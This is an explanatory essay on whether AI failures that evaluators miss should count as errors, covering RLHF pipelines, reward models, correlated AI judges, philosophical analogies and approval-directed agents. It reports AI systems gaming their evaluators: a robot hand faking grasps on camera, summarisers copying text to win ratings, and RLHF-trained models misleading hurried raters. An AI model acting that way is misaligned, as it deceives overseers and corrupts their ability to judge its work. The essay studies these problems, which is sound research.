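# Should failures that evaluators do not notice count as errors in AI training and evaluation?

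## How evaluators' judgements come to define error

Developers train and test many AI systems on the judgements of an *evaluator*, which may be a person, a panel or another AI model. The evaluator decides whether an output is good, or which of two outputs is better. Developers rely on these judgements because many tasks, such as writing a summary or giving advice, have no answer key, but people can usually tell a better output from a worse one, or believe they can. When the evaluator's verdict is the only evidence of quality, developers record an output as an error only if the evaluator flags it. People disagree about whether error should be *defined* that way, and about whether training on such verdicts favours the failures that evaluators overlook.

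OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing a method developed with DeepMind, describes an early case involving a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp objects. People watched video clips of its behaviour and picked the ones that came closer to the goal. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp on video. The researchers noticed this and fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

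If nobody had noticed that the grasp was empty, evaluators would have kept approving it, training would have kept reinforcing the pose, and the robot would have looked competent in a count of flagged attempts. Most people would still want to call the empty grasp an error, since the object is either in the hand or it isn't. Unnoticed errors are harder to define in a summary or a piece of advice, where it is less clear what fact would settle the question.

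### From outputs to a reward

The robot hand was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. RLHF has four steps, and a failure can go unrecorded at any of them.

The system first produces outputs, and the developers pick a very small share of them for evaluators to look at. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) collected feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the environment, because they wanted to reduce the human time that training required. As a result, no evaluator looks directly at most of what the system does.

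In the 2017 experiments, an evaluator compared two clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on average to answer. The instructions read: "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." When an evaluator could not compare two clips, Christiano and colleagues left the pair out of the database. They also changed some tasks to suit what evaluators could see. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalise large torques (twisting forces) at the joints. Since a person watching a video can't see torque, they removed the penalty, so using excessive force no longer counted as a fault.

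Language models brought further gaps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early language model that follows users' requests. OpenAI generally told evaluators to skip items for which they lacked the expertise. This is reasonable advice, but it removes judgements where failures would be hardest to spot. Because of cost, most comparisons got a label from only one evaluator, although evaluators agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Early in the project, the team asked evaluators whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it took too much guesswork about how people would use the output. Ranking also misses errors that every candidate answer shares. If they all repeat the same false claim, the ranking records only how they differ in other respects.

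In the third step the developers train a *reward model*, a model that predicts evaluators' ratings. It assigns each output a score *r*, and the standard formula turns two scores into a predicted preference:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Equal scores predict an even split, and a two-point lead for A predicts that evaluators will choose A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded judgements as well as possible. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that an evaluator answers at random. Random mistakes average out with enough data, but a mistake that most evaluators make in the same direction is indistinguishable from a preference in the data. If evaluators reliably favour the fake grasp over a clumsy real one, the best-fitting reward model gives the fake grasp the higher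 score.

The reward model can miss even failures that evaluators flag, because it imitates their judgements imperfectly. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model predicted the choices of the evaluators it had learned from 72% of the time and those of new evaluators 70% of the time, which is close to how often the evaluators agreed with one another.

The last step is optimisation. The system produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more frequent, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. For InstructGPT, this step used 31,000 prompts without any human labels. If the reward model is out of date, the system can learn strange behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their ratings at the start of training and none later, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to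 avoid losing points without ever trying to score, and kept up the same rally indefinitely, which anyone watching would have objected to. Developers therefore repeat the whole process, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook account, describes RLHF in production as ongoing, with teams continually updating both the preference data and the reward models.

### What people want, what they approve, what the model scores

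The Pong rally and the robot hand failed at different points. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that make the difference clear. The *true reward* is what the developers actually want, such as a correct program. The *observed reward* is what evaluators approve under ordinary conditions, often in a hurry, based on how good the output looks given what they can see. The third quantity is the score the reward model gives during training. For the robot, these are whether the hand has grasped the object, whether a person approves the clip, and the number the reward model assigns.

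The Pong agent earned a high score for behaviour that evaluators would not have approved. Fresh ratings correct this kind of failure because people who recognise a bad output can reject it, so Wen and colleagues regard it as the less harmful of the two. The robot hand won evaluators' approval without grasping the object, and more ratings from the same people watching the same video would only have confirmed the mistake. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about AI evaluators by writing an evaluator's score as true reward plus bias plus noise. Averaging many scores reduces the noise but not the bias they share.

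Approval may also be a poor guide to what evaluators want. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer rating questions without a settled opinion. When they removed highly inconsistent evaluators from the data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

Testing does not automatically fix these problems, because the test often consists of more ratings. Ouyang and colleagues used evaluators' preferences as their main measure. They also reported that on tasks where the answer should come from a supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for its predecessor, GPT-3. This appears to be a real improvement, but the figures include only inventions that evaluators caught.

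In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to write summaries using 60,000 human comparisons. Evaluators preferred its summaries to the human-written references on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The model achieved this largely by copying, and 98% of the sentences in its news summaries came whole from the source. The researchers suspected that evaluators were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy, and admitted that they had failed to detect and penalise the behaviour. It isn't clear how bad the copying was, since nobody had told the evaluators to mark it down and copied sentences are usually true. The team's own check found 29 of 30 news summaries accurate. But nobody would have known to ask whether the copying was a problem from the ratings alone, and Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous"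 to test a model with the same group of evaluators who had trained it.

### Noticed failures, unnoticed failures and the miss rate

A *failure* here is an output that does not do what was wanted, whether or not anyone points it out. It is a *noticed failure* if the evaluator flags it and an *unnoticed failure* if the evaluator approves it or passes over it. Take an invented case in which an evaluator checks 100 outputs, 30 of them failures:

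| | Evaluator flags it | Evaluator approves it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Failure** | Noticed failure: 18 | Unnoticed failure: 12 | 30 |
| **Not a failure** | False alarm: 5 | Sound output, approved: 65 | 70 |
| **Total** | 23 | 77 | 100 |

A training run or test score based on this evaluator's verdicts uses only the bottom row, which shows 23 flags and 77 approvals. The 12 unnoticed failures earn the same reward as the 65 sound outputs, and the 5 false alarms count against the system as much as the 18 failures the evaluator caught. Filling in the four inner cells requires a second source of information, such as an answer key or an expert with more time.

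The *miss rate* is the share of failures that the evaluator approves, here 12 out of 30, or 40%. Some papers call it the false positive rate, because the evaluator marks a wrong output as correct. It is easy to confuse with the share of approved outputs that are failures, which here is 12 out of 77, or about 16%.

Now suppose that after more training the evaluator flags only 14 outputs in 100, and that 5 of those are false alarms, as before. The system may have improved and now fail 15 times, with the miss rate still at 40%, so that the evaluator catches 9 failures and misses 6. Or it may still fail 30 times while the miss rate has risen to 70%, so that the evaluator catches 9 and misses 21. The bottom row is the same in both cases, and shows the same apparent progress from 77 approvals to 86. The second case is plausible, since Wen and colleagues found that the miss rate of time-limited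 evaluators rose after RLHF.

### Why evaluators miss things

Time and pay explain some of the errors that evaluators miss. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out that developers often pay evaluators per example, which rewards cutting corners. Task design can also discourage evaluators from flagging errors. In the annotation experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who had to correct every label they marked as wrong left more wrong labels unchanged, though this tendency to save work was weak.

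Other misses happen because the evaluator has only a partial view, as with the robot hand, where more time would not have helped. Sometimes evaluators have everything they need and still miss the error. Casper and colleagues cite one study in which evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries, and another in which people overlooked security holes in code that an AI assistant had helped to write. They say better procedures could reduce careless mistakes, but they class the difficulty of judging hard tasks as a fundamental limit of the method.

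Style can also affect evaluators' judgements. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) presents the hypothesis that people are more likely to believe assertive statements than hesitant ones, and that they take complex wording as a sign of knowledge. In the rating exercise in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators treated dense answers with many references as better, whether or not the references were credible or relevant.

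Evaluators may also be too lenient with agreeable answers, but the evidence is mixed. Cheng (2025) reports experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their lives with an AI model. Participants rated flattering answers as higher in quality, although those answers left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. Stanford (2026) adds in its account of the research that participants called the flattering and non-flattering models objective at the same rate, so they apparently did not notice the difference. Yet *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets of human preferences and found the preferred answers only modestly more agreeable than the rejected ones. In one dataset, evaluators chose among four answers and picked the most agreeable one just 5.3% of the time. A general preference for flattery seems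 too simple an explanation for what models learn from ratings.

### When the evaluator is an AI model

AI models now do much of this judging. According to *Rubric Dropout* (2026), having a model score answers against a written list of criteria has become a standard way to train on tasks without checkable answers. The paper also found that a system trained for long enough against such a judge learns to satisfy the judge without writing better answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most evaluation pipelines either treat the AI judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rule-of-thumb corrections.

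AI judges don't get tired, and one can run ten of them for less than the price of a person. Ten judges are worth less than they seem, however, if they fail on the same items. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.206 between the errors of ten AI judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

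$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.206} \approx 3.5$$

Stronger judges made fewer errors but had a larger share of them in common. Three leading models from different companies were each 91–93% accurate on one benchmark, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges are each wrong on 8 items in 100, they would both be wrong on fewer than one of them by chance. At 7.7 times that rate, they are both wrong on about five, and their agreement on those items doesn't show that they are right.

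A judge can also notice a failure without the record showing it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The AI judge had noticed such problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, mostly about the agent mishandling order confirmations, but its scoring form had no category for those, so nearly all went under "brand voice". The gate did not use the judge's scores anyway. This is a small sample from one company's product, so the numbers won't carry over, but it is a useful warning that a failure counts as flagged in a training run or a test score only if it reaches the record.

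### Three definitions, and two questions

There are three main candidates for what makes an output an error:

- On the *evaluator-relative definition*, an output is an error if and only if the actual evaluator flags it.
- On the *idealised* version, an output is an error if and only if the same evaluator would flag it given more time, information or help.
- On the *independent* definition, an output is an error if and only if it fails to do what was wanted, whatever any evaluator says or would say.

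Under the first definition, the robot hand's empty grasp became an error only when an evaluator objected to it. Under the other two, it was an error from the start. The second definition counts it as an error because another camera angle would have changed the evaluator's mind, and the third because the hand was not holding anything. These two definitions differ in cases where even a very well-informed evaluator might be wrong, or where it is doubtful that there is a fact to be wrong about.

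Much of the argument over these definitions confuses what an error is with what a training signal can use. A training signal has to be a number that developers can obtain for thousands of outputs at a bearable cost, so it must come from recorded verdicts or an automatic check. Christiano and colleagues wrote that they would use human feedback "to define the task", which accurately describes their algorithm, because it had no other measure of success. Someone who accepts the independent definition can train a model in exactly the same way while treating the verdicts as evidence of failure, some of it mistaken. A developer who objects that unnoticed failures are no use as a training signal is right, but the objection doesn't settle whether those failures are errors.

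## The view that the evaluator's verdict is the standard

The evaluator-relative definition counts an output as an error only if the evaluator flagged it. If verdicts are instead treated as evidence of failure, it is fair to ask how anyone can observe the failure itself, since the only way to check an output's correctness is to make another judgement about it. Perhaps, then, "error" has no other useful meaning. The robot hand example makes this argument look weaker than it is.

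### A practice more than a thesis

Most people who rely on the definition don't argue for it. They need something to compare a model with, so they treat the verdicts they already have as the truth. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) do this openly in *SEAL*. They took a public dataset of 160,800 pairs of AI answers in which people had picked the better answer in each pair, treated those picks as "ground truth", and measured how often a reward model trained on the dataset matched them. In 26% of the pairs, the reward model scored the rejected answer higher, which Revel and colleagues call "alignment resistance".

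If the picks are the truth, the reward model is wrong about every one of those pairs. The team's follow-up makes that doubtful. They had GPT-4 Turbo, a separate AI model, label the same answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Its labels did not differ within 73% of the pairs. Where they did differ, they favored the people's pick 86% of the time if the reward model had scored that pick higher both before and after training on the dataset, but only 34% of the time if it had scored the rejected answer higher both times. Two AI models may share a bias, so this doesn't prove the people wrong. But Revel and colleagues suggest that the reward model may be right to reward good features in some of the rejected answers. They could not say that if they thought the picks were the truth, so "ground truth" was an assumption they made in order to start measuring.

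A more considered defence of training on human judgements comes from Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on human preferences. Looking back in 2023, he argued mainly that the basic solution should come first, because the deeper problems of getting AI systems to do what people want are hard to work on without it, and because most fields advance by solving one real problem at a time. By his account, most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that learning from expensive human judgements was impractical for mundane reasons, so they took little interest in the deeper ways it might fail. A working system let people study those failures instead of only predicting them. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also require a model to learn from an expensive overseer, so they can reuse the same engineering.

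This supports RLHF as a method, but not defining errors by the evaluator's verdict. Christiano, who also rejects the charge that RLHF merely hides problems, had expected simple versions of it to run into trouble, partly because evaluating consequences is hard. That difficulty implies that evaluators can get it wrong.

### Every check ends in a judgement

The argument from measurability starts from the fact that a standard is useless unless someone can apply it, and applying one to an AI output always seems to depend on someone's judgement. Somebody wrote the answer key. A programmer decided what an automatic test of a program checks. The expert with more time, who might fill in the inner cells of a table of noticed and unnoticed failures, is another evaluator. So anyone who appeals to the "real" failures behind the verdicts is appealing to something nobody has ever consulted directly.

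Physicists had a similar argument a century ago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces it to Percy Bridgman, who created pressures at Harvard nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before. All the known gauges broke down at those pressures, so he wondered how he could know what pressure he had reached. In 1927 he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On that view, an error could be defined as whatever an evaluator flags, just as length is defined as what a ruler measures.

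The philosopher Donald Gillies objected that if the measuring method defines the concept, the method is automatically valid, so there is no point in asking whether it is. The invented evaluator discussed earlier flagged 18 of 30 failures and 5 sound outputs. On the evaluator-relative definition, there were 23 errors, the 12 unflagged failures were successes, and the miss rate was zero. The miss rate would be zero for any evaluator, however careless, and a developer could eliminate all errors by hiring someone who approves everything. Choosing a careful evaluator in advance, as a defender might suggest, would not solve the problem, because a careful evaluator is one who catches more errors, and on this definition there are no errors beyond those the evaluator flags.

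Bridgman also held that, strictly speaking, two methods of measurement define two concepts, which should have two names. He allowed a single name if both methods gave the same numbers, within experimental error, wherever both could be used. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that this would leave science with endless concepts of length and temperature. The problem is worse for AI evaluation because evaluators often disagree, as InstructGPT's did, and each would arguably need their own concept of error.

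Bridgman later conceded that his remark equating meanings with operations, taken out of context, was "obviously going too far." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologists who adopted his idea came to use operational definitions provisionally, to specify which observable signs they would count. A developer can use an evaluator's flag in the same way. Every claim about an error is fallible, and that part of the argument is important, but it doesn't follow that the claim is *about* somebody's judgement. When Bridgman's gauges failed, there was still some pressure in the apparatus, and he looked for new ways to measure it.

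### Matters of taste

Suppose a user asks for a warm birthday message, reads two drafts and picks one. It would be odd to tell them that the other draft was really warmer, or that they really liked it more. On this view, the user's verdict in such a case *makes* the draft a success. This is a better argument than the one from measurability because it doesn't depend on anything being hidden from the evaluator.

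The closest thing to a developed thesis of this kind is *perspectivism*, the view that the true label for an item can depend on who is judging. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a weak form, which includes several perspectives when people label data, and a strong form, which also wants the model's output to reflect them. The paper applies perspectivism to tasks with several plausible labels, such as deciding whether a comment is offensive. Even on these tasks, people can make mistakes because they misread the instructions or stop paying attention, and the paper calls for methods to tell such noise from real differences in outlook.

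They also separate two reasons why people might disagree. Whether a slur is hate speech can depend on who wrote it, since some groups have reclaimed words once used against them. An evaluator who doesn't know the writer lacks a relevant fact, and learning it may show that the first verdict was wrong. By contrast, everyone understands the sentence "I hate boomers", and people still disagree about whether boomers can be a target of hate speech. The evaluator-relative definition fits this second kind of disagreement much better than the first.

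Disagreement among evaluators isn't enough to identify the cases where their verdict is the standard. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) notes that people disagree even about medical diagnoses and parts of speech, and that the boundary between tasks with one true answer and tasks without one remains poorly defined. When two doctors disagree about a diagnosis, the patient's illness is still a matter of fact.

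Another problem is that the argument supports the *user's* verdict, and the evaluator in a training run usually isn't the user. A paid evaluator who marks a birthday message as warm is guessing what a stranger would like, and that guess can be false. Even users may have no preference to report, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that people often answer rating questions without a settled opinion. A user may also like a message today and change their mind on reflection, which is one reason to prefer an idealised evaluator.

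### Final rulings and correct ones

A training run needs a label for each comparison, and a competition needs a winner. Neither could finish if every verdict stayed open to challenge, so some verdict has to be final. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, compares AI evaluation to professional wargaming, where the results of moves can't be calculated and a referee decides what each one achieves. He cites a wargaming expert who calls the referee the dominant player, because whoever decides how moves turn out controls the reality that everyone else sees. An AI judge has the same control, because its ruling is what gets recorded.

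H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher, examined this kind of authority in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, chapter 7 of *The Concept of Law*. Calling a supreme court's ruling wrong changes nobody's rights or duties, so some lawyers concluded that the law is whatever the courts say it is. Hart answered by comparing the court to a scorer in a game. Players can keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule, and they mostly agree. If they then appoint a scorer whose rulings are final, the score is in one sense whatever the scorer says, since no one can challenge it. But the scoring rule hasn't changed, and the scorer's duty is to apply it. If the scorer records a run for a batsman who didn't run, the run counts even though the ruling is a mistake.

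Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", which has no scoring rule beyond whatever the scorer chooses. That scorer cannot be wrong, because there is no separate rule to misapply. Players who keep their own score in this game can only predict what the scorer will decide, whereas cricket players apply the same scoring rule as the scorer, but unofficially.

In real sports, a decision can be final without being correct. In baseball, the official scorer's report prevails over a league statistician's records if the two conflict, according to the Baseball Rules Academy's *9.01 Official Scorer (General Rules)*. Rod Symington, a squash rules official, writes that the referee's decision on the score is final "even if she is wrong", and recalls a top referee overruling the marker when everyone in the arena knew the referee was mistaken.

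The evaluator-relative definition treats every task as scorer's discretion, the game in which the score is whatever the scorer says it is. A reward model resembles a player in that game because it only predicts evaluators' verdicts. The developers of the robot hand wanted it to grasp the object, so they changed the scene to stop evaluators approving an empty grasp. They would have had no reason to do so in scorer's discretion, which makes their task closer to cricket. Hart's comparison also gives a rough limit on how much error a test can absorb. He thought that cricket survives a few bad rulings, but that if they become frequent and the players accept them, the game is no longer cricket. By analogy, a coding test is no longer a test of coding if its judge regularly passes broken programs.

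Rules are vague in some cases, and there a scorer or judge has to choose. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* stresses that Hart did not deny this. He objected only to the claim that it makes all adjudication a matter of scorer's discretion. An instruction such as "make this paragraph friendlier" is vague in nearly every case, so Hart's objection has much less force there.

### Procedures that make their outcomes right

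In political philosophy, Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999) gives a clearer account of when a verdict could be both final and correct. It distinguishes procedures by how they relate to a just outcome. A criminal trial is *imperfect procedural justice* because there is an independent fact about whether the defendant committed the offence, but no procedure is sure to find it. Cutting a cake can be *perfect* procedural justice because equal slices are the independent standard, and a person who cuts the cake and takes the last slice will meet it. Gambling is *pure* procedural justice because no independent standard exists for checking the outcome. If people freely make fair bets and nobody cheats, the final distribution of cash is fair whatever it is. Neither Rawls nor Hart wrote about AI, so applying their work to evaluators is an analogy.

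Picking a boat's name from ten options is close to the gambling case, because the user's choice settles which name is right. An evaluator checking a summary against its source is much more like a jury. The evaluator-relative definition in effect treats all evaluation like the gambling case.

Rawls adds a condition that causes trouble even in the boat example. In pure procedural justice, people must actually carry out the procedure. A distribution of cash isn't fair merely because fair bets *could* have produced it. But evaluators never see most of what a system does in training. A reward model predicts their verdicts instead, so the procedure isn't carried out for those outputs. Taken literally, the definition implies that none of them could be an error, however bad it was. One could change "flags" to "would flag", but that replaces the actual verdict with a hypothetical one.

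### When two evaluators disagree

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports the marks for one answer from the Thai bar exam. Three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave it 1 complained that it left out Section 1023/1, the decisive provision. The one who gave it 7 thought the answer implied the section without naming it. Three AI judges gave it 5.5 or 6 and also noticed the missing citation.

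On the evaluator-relative definition, the answer is an error for the first examiner and a success for the other two, just as a shop can be near for one person and far for another. This is consistent, but it implies that the examiners don't disagree, since each has correctly reported a verdict. Their comments suggest that they do disagree, about whether an answer is good enough if it relies on a provision without naming it. They could discuss that by looking at the law and the marking scheme.

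A defender can appoint a panel. The human examiners' median mark is 7 and their mean is about 5.3, so the result may depend on how the panel combines its votes. The usual reason for trusting a majority is a *jury theorem*, a result about how likely a majority is to be correct. If three judges vote independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

$$P = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

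If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority verdict is right 89.6% of the time. But both figures are probabilities of being *correct*, and Dietrich and Spiekermann write in *Jury Theorems* that the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems is that an objectively correct alternative exists. Someone who says that the majority's verdict is all there is to correctness can't also use a jury theorem as a reason to trust the majority.

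The independence assumption is doubtful too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges reported a contradiction where the reference labels had none. A defender could object that the reference labels are verdicts too. The objection has some merit, since Khurana and colleagues include judging what follows from a sentence among the tasks that depend on personal interpretation. But the defender then has to say which set of verdicts is authoritative, and any good reason for choosing one, such as expertise or care, is a reason to think it more likely to be right.

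### When an evaluator says "I missed that"

Suppose an evaluator approves a program on Monday, finds a bug in it on Tuesday, and says, "I missed that." If the evaluator's verdict defines what counts as an error, this statement is false, because the program had no error on Monday and became faulty on Tuesday without anyone changing it.

Specifying a time makes the definition clearer. If Monday's verdict counts, the program is permanently a success and the bug is irrelevant. If the verdict at some deadline counts, the evaluator has a chance to revise it. Baseball has a similar rule. Defector's *Cast Off the Tyranny of the Official Scorer* explains that scorers can change their minds within 24 hours and that teams can appeal. A deadline is a good way to make a ruling final, but it doesn't explain why a scorer would look at a play again, which is to find out whether the first ruling was right.

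Tying the definition to a time also doesn't distinguish a correction from an arbitrary change in the verdict. Epstein had an AI judge rule on 378 player actions from nine games. The judge set a target for each action, and a 20-sided die decided whether the action succeeded. The rolls were held fixed so that only the rulings could change the outcome. When the judge ruled on the same actions again, it changed 3 to 6% of outcomes if it had started from a rulebook's number and 14 to 16% if it had set the target alone. It had learned nothing between rulings. Under a definition tied to a time, each ruling was correct when the judge made it, as were the verdicts on the program before and after the evaluator found the bug. Epstein didn't measure which rulings were right, and warns that a stable ruling isn't necessarily correct.

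He also tried a panel of four AI judges. The panel changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of passes changed by only 8, so 24 outcomes must have changed in one direction and 16 in the other. A developer who switched between the rulebook and the panel as the official ruling would see nearly the same score, even though 40 actions had changed between success and failure.

### When a better evaluator overrules

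*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports how AI models did on the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4o judged their answers and had both the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. Its scores for style and language were broadly similar to the official committee's, but it marked the legal substance more generously and overlooked many weaknesses that the committee had found.

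The natural description is that GPT-4o missed those weaknesses and the committee caught them. Under the evaluator-relative definition, one can say only that the two gave different verdicts. A defender can add that the committee has the higher authority, as an appeal court does. That settles whose marks count without explaining why the committee's marks are better, and an authority may be worse than the body it overrules. Appeals also have to stop somewhere, as Hart observed, and whoever hears the last one is as fallible as anyone else.

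A developer can't assume that a stronger model is a better evaluator. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a stronger AI judge failed 40 of 55 episodes in which an agent had done everything correctly. Giving it the relevant policy document made it stricter but no better at telling good work from bad. A simpler evaluator that checked the agent's work at the point of commitment failed only 2 of the 55. If the stronger judge's verdict were the standard, those 40 correct episodes would be errors by definition, and the comparison that revealed the judge's mistakes would make no sense.

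### Where the definition holds

The three cases suggest a rough test based on what evaluators would naturally say if they reversed their verdict. Someone who stops liking a colour scheme says "I've changed my mind", and their earlier choice wasn't a mistake. But someone who finds an invented quotation in a summary they had approved says "I missed that", and approving it was a mistake.

By that test, the definition holds for a fairly small class of tasks. These are choices of tone, style, name or layout in which the person judging is the one whose preference matters, has seen the whole output and has actually made the choice. The definition doesn't hold for programs, factual summaries, legal analysis or bookings, where a verdict can be final for a training run and still be wrong. Offensiveness and the quality of advice fall in between, because an evaluator has real discretion over borderline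 cases but can still overlook a plain threat or a dangerous dose.

Many ordinary requests contain both sorts of task. Someone who asks for a letter of condolence gets to decide whether it sounds sincere, but whether the dead person's name is right doesn't depend on their approval, and they may well approve the letter without checking the name.

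## The view that the standard is a better-informed evaluator's verdict

Someone who approves a letter of condolence without noticing that it gets the dead person's name wrong would reject it as soon as a friend pointed out the mistake. The idealised definition makes that hypothetical rejection the standard. Evaluators still decide what counts as good work, but a hurried verdict is not final.

### Approval upon reflection

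The best-developed version of this idea comes from Paul Christiano, who proposed it as a way to build AI agents. His post *Approval directed agents*, copied on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes an agent, Arthur, overseen by a person, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to rate anything, so he can oversee many agents at once. Given an AI system that could answer questions in plain English, Christiano would ask it what score from 0 to 1 Hugh would give the action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

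Christiano puts the rule more generally in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, a later post. He writes *V(a)* for the extent to which the operator would consider action *a* good "upon reflection". Allowing for the agent's uncertainty about what the operator would conclude, the agent picks

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[V(a)]$$

This is a rule for choosing actions. It yields a definition of error only if we add that an output is an error whenever the operator would disapprove of it upon reflection. Christiano doesn't add that, and in Arbital's *In defense of maximization* he writes that people don't actually care whether an AI system takes actions they approve of, but use approval as a proxy for good consequences. He seems to think the reflective verdict is a good training target but could still be wrong.

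The definition based on his rule fixes most of the problems with using the actual verdict as the standard. Under it, an evaluator who finds a bug on Tuesday can correctly say that she missed it on Monday. The definition also covers outputs that nobody looks at, because it depends only on what the evaluator *would* have said. But it doesn't guarantee that evaluators will agree. The Thai bar examiners could each spend a day with the answer and the marking scheme and still differ over whether implying a provision is as good as naming it.

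### How long to reflect, and with what knowledge

A bug that takes a week to find isn't an error under a definition that gives the evaluator only a few hours. A longer period catches more failures, but it may change the evaluator. Christiano worries that someone who thought for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that they were living in a simulation. He would rather ask what a person would say after a few hours at their own desk under normal conditions.

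A usable version of this view has to list ordinary conditions for the evaluator, such as a number of hours, a set of documents and a particular assistant. Defining error by the verdict of an evaluator who makes no mistakes is circular, because the definition uses the idea it is supposed to explain. Christiano also calls it a tricky philosophical problem to infer from a person's behaviour what they would do if they made no mistakes.

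An evaluator's extra knowledge can also distort a rating. Suppose Arthur has to decide whether to drive across a bridge with a 1% chance of collapsing, and expects Hugh to know for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the better option and 0 to the other, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01. The higher expected rating leads Arthur to drive, although a collapse would be far worse than a delay.

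Christiano suggests that Hugh should mark down risky behaviour even when it works out, and should penalise a collapse much more heavily than excessive caution. If a safe crossing gets 1, waiting gets 0.995 and a collapse gets 0, driving has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur waits. Defining error by a better-informed evaluator's verdict is therefore incomplete. An evaluator who knows that the bridge held might call a reckless crossing a success, so anyone using this definition must also specify whether the evaluator should judge the decision by its result or by what the agent could have known.

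### What the evaluator cannot appreciate

Christiano acknowledges a drawback of the idealised definition. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the less able of the two limits how good its decisions can be. Suppose a chess program finds a sacrifice that wins the game thirty moves later, but Hugh still thinks it is a blunder after analysing it for an afternoon. Under the idealised definition, the sacrifice is an error, while a losing move would be a success if Hugh admired it. Christiano accepts that an optimal agent would make moves that are actually good, whatever Hugh thinks of them.

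He thinks the limit is less severe than it looks, partly because Hugh's reflection is hypothetical. It can therefore take longer than would be practical and include powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. Hugh could also judge smaller decisions, such as the chess program's choices about which lines of play to explore, instead of its final move. If Hugh would think carefully about each of billions of these decisions, the resulting system could be much more capable than he is.

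Hugh also needs to know only everything that the AI system knows, and nothing more. Christiano describes an AI system that has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. People could find out which with enough reflection, but to reward the right choice, the evaluator only has to work out which box is more likely to contain the diamond given what the system knows. If the system's evidence makes it 70% likely that the diamond is in the left box, an evaluator with the same evidence and at least as much time to think will also favour that box. This requirement is much less demanding than knowing everything, but it is still hard to meet.

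### The informed oversight problem

The difficulty of knowing what the agent knows is called the *informed oversight problem*. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), on the LessWrong forum's wiki, presents a formal version. An agent A produces an output *y*, and an overseer B gives it a reward *B(y)*. B wants A to try its best to maximise *U(y)*, the output's actual value to B.

Paying *B(y)* is as good as paying *U(y)* if B's payment is an *efficient* estimate of *U(y)* relative to A. Roughly, this means that A can't predict which way B will err. One way to write the condition is that for every output A might choose,

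$$\mathbb{E}_A[B(y)] = \mathbb{E}_A[U(y)]$$

where the subscript means that A calculates the averages from what it knows. The output with the highest expected payment is then also the output with the highest expected value. B can make large mistakes without doing any harm, as long as A can't tell in advance which outputs they favour.

Even a more capable overseer may not meet this condition, because A can have thoughts while producing *y* that B never has. In one of jessicat's examples, A solves a Sudoku puzzle and hands over part of its solution. B is better at Sudoku and can find solutions of its own, but most of them don't match A's fragment, so B can't tell whether the fragment belongs to any complete solution.

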